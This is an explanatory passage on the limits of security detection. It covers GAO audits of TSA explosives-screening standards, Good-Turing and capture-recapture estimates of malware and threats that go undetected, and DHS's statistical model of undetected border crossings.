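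TSA first wanted to test whether the new settings would cause more false alarms and require more staff. It put off those tests because it expected a computer model of how explosives damage aircraft to lead to another revision. The model still wasn't finished in April 2011. Checking the false alarm rate was reasonable, but waiting for perfect requirements left some machines on a standard more than 12 years old.

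TSA revised the requirements again in January 2010, partly in response to immediate threats. Manufacturers needed data on the explosives to write the detection software, and collecting it took longer than planned because some of the materials were so unstable. This contributed to a delay of more than seven months in buying the machines. Officers resolve alarms from these scanners with trace detectors, which test a swab for explosive residue. GAO noticed that TSA didn't require the trace detectors to recognise every explosive on the scanners' new list, so a trace test could clear a new explosive that a scanner had correctly flagged.

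In December 2019, GAO reported that new screening technology took two to seven years to develop, certify, test and deploy. All fully deployed equipment met standards from 2012 or earlier, and each type had two or three newer standards that TSA had not yet put into effect.

| Equipment | Standard approved | In airports |
|---|---|---|
| Body scanners | January 2012 | October 2014 to September 2017 |
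| Checked-baggage scanners | 2014 | Whole fleet expected by September 2023 |
| Body scanners | February 2016 | None by August 2019 |

Body scanners didn't meet the 2016 standard because the manufacturer hadn't been able to build the technology. TSA sets some standards beyond what machines can do, to give manufacturers a target, so a delay doesn't always mean TSA is failing to use an available detector. A new standard also doesn't always add much. Officials said scanners for bottled liquids already had most of the capabilities in a 2017 standard that TSA hadn't adopted.

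A machine can also get worse after it reaches the airport. GAO found that some trace detectors and liquid scanners that DHS tested in 2015 and 2016 no longer met their requirements. TSA now reviews deployed equipment, but it can't use live or imitation explosives at airports, so it measures things like image quality instead. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* objected that TSA had tested a cargo scanner with an image-quality kit without confirming that the results could stand in for a detection rate. Detection requires a clear image, but the software can still miss an explosive that the image shows clearly.

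Newer checkpoint scanners should be easier to update, because TSA says adding capabilities requires only new software. But by September 2025 TSA had installed 1,011 of the 2,263 scanners it needs, and officials told GAO that reduced funding could delay completion until fiscal year 2044. Until then, many checkpoints will not receive updates made for the new scanners.

### Using families seen once to predict new ones

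Suppose an antivirus company has confirmed 1,000 malicious files, and 40 of them are the only known members of their families. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, predicts how often the next file will come from a family the company hasn't seen:

P(next file is from an unseen family) ≈ n₁/n = 40/1,000 = 4%

Here n₁ is the number of families seen exactly once and n is the number of files. To see why this works, suppose one of the 1,000 files is removed at random. Its family is missing from the other 999 only if the file is one of the 40 whose family appears once, so the chance of picking a file that would have been new is 4 percent. If another 20 families appear exactly twice, the approximate 95 percent interval is 2.3 to 5.7 percent.

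The estimate depends on how the company defines a family, since narrower definitions produce more families that appear only once. It also assumes that future files come from the same mixture as past ones. If malware authors abandon their old families next month, most new files could come from unseen families while the estimate stays at 4 percent.

The more serious problem is that the company's 1,000 files are all ones it detected. Suppose it detects 90 percent of files from families it has seen but only 30 percent from unseen families. If 4 percent of detected files come from unseen families, then about 11 percent of all malicious files do. Of 1,200 malicious files, 133 would come from unseen families, and the company would detect 40 of those and miss 93. It could correct the estimate if it knew both detection rates, and a retrospective test might provide a rough figure for the unseen families.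 But if its products can't detect a family at all, that family adds nothing to n₁ or n.

### Comparing what two detectors find

Capture-recapture estimates the number of threats that two detectors both missed. Biologists developed the method to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose detector A finds 80 threats and detector B finds 60, with 48 in common. A found 48 of B's 60 threats, or 80 percent. If A is equally good at finding the threats that B missed, its 80 threats are 80 percent of the total:

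N ≈ (80 × 60)/48 = 100

Together the detectors found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different threats, so about 8 got past both. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, with an approximate 95 percent interval of 0 to 16.

The calculation requires the detectors to succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely if some threats are harder to detect than others. Suppose there are 100 threats. Half are easy, and each detector finds 90 percent of them. The other half are hard, and each finds 10 percent.

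| | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated misses | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 easy | 90 | 90 | 81 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 easy, 50 hard | 50 | 50 | 41 | 61 | 2 | 41 |

The second row also applies when concealers adapt. If all 100 threats were easy to detect last year and half the concealers have since switched to a harder method, the estimated total falls from 100 to 61 even though the number of threats hasn't changed. An agency could easily conclude that smuggling has fallen by 39 percent.

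The estimate can also be too high if one detector is good at finding metal and the other at finding explosives, because they will find few of the same threats. For malware, the estimate is probably usually too low, because products share methods and sometimes software. In the AV-Comparatives test, BullGuard, eScan, F-Secure and Lavasoft each had exactly 19 false alarms, which suggests that they used the same scanning engine. Zhu, Shi and colleagues observe in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* that products often disagree about a file, but disagreement doesn't make their errors independent.

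The same test shows how much independence matters. Bitdefender failed to stop 15 files and F-Secure failed to stop 102. If their failures were independent, about one file would have got past both, but if F-Secure also missed every file that Bitdefender missed, 15 would have. These totals are consistent with either number of shared failures.

The estimate also leaves out threats that neither detector can register. If the original example had 50 more threats of this kind, the counts would still be 80, 60 and 48, so the estimate would still be 8 misses, but the true number would be 58. A third detector can reveal some kinds of dependence between the first two, but it won't help with these 50 unless it measures something different.

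For threats common enough to show up in a sample, random inspection gives a better estimate of how many were missed than a second scanner does, because items are picked regardless of what the first detector found, and a thorough search can find threats that no scanner registers.

### The model of undetected border entries

The US government uses a method related to capture-recapture to estimate how many people cross the border unlawfully between official crossings. Some of the people whom Border Patrol catches and returns to Mexico try again, and Border Patrol catches some of them a second time. In its simplest form, the relationship is

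r = p(1 − d), so p = r/(1 − d)

where r is the share of returned people who are caught again, d is the share who give up after being caught, and p is the chance of being caught on any attempt. Border Patrol's records supply r. Estimating d is harder, and DHS relies on a Mexican research centre's survey, which asks people who have been returned whether they intend to try again. A statistical model then uses characteristics such as age and gender to extend the answers to people who weren't surveyed.

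For fiscal year 2020, DHS estimated that Border Patrol caught 66 percent of people who tried to cross, with a range of 60 to 74 percent, and that 71 percent of those caught gave up, according to GAO's *Reporting on Border Security Metrics Could Be Improved* (2023). The simple formula then gives an r of about 19 percent. With the same r, p would be 49 percent if 61 percent gave up and 80 percent if 76 percent did, so a modest error in what people say they intend to do can cause a large error in the estimated share caught. When DHS refined its calculations, the estimated share giving up fell by 1 to 3 percentage points and the estimated share caught fell by as much as 7.

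The published range doesn't account for the possibility that the model no longer fits the people crossing. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation, developed the model of who gives up in 2016, using survey answers from 2002 to 2015. The model applies only to Mexican nationals. Because of this and other restrictions, the method used only about 20 percent of apprehensions at the southwest border in recent years. The number of people DHS encountered or apprehended there rose from about 331,000 in fiscal year 2015 to 1.7 million in 2021, including many more from countries other than Mexico. DHS added newer survey data, but GAO found that DHS had never reassessed whether the model's inputs and structure still predicted well.

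The survey didn't take place in 2021, and DHS had no usable results for fiscal years 2021 and 2022. For those years it reported the number of people whom agents had seen or who had left traces such as footprints. This counts only detected entries, so it can't replace an estimate of undetected ones. In June 2026 GAO reported that DHS had since changed its method to use older survey data, but still hadn't assessed the inputs or the type of model. Using older data seems a poor solution when the main concern is that the population has changed.

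DHS's statistics office has considered replacing the model with a simulator that CBP has been developing since 2017. The simulator combines data on sensors and patrols with assumptions about how migrants respond to them, but it requires no assumptions about whether people intend to try again. The office thought its estimate of people who were seen but got away was too high, though it had not written up an evaluation.

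GAO points out that nobody can fully validate either model's estimate of undetected entries against observed data. DHS could still test part of an estimate by adding temporary sensors to randomly chosen stretches of border and comparing the crossings they record with the model's predictions. Crossings that the extra sensors also missed would remain uncounted.
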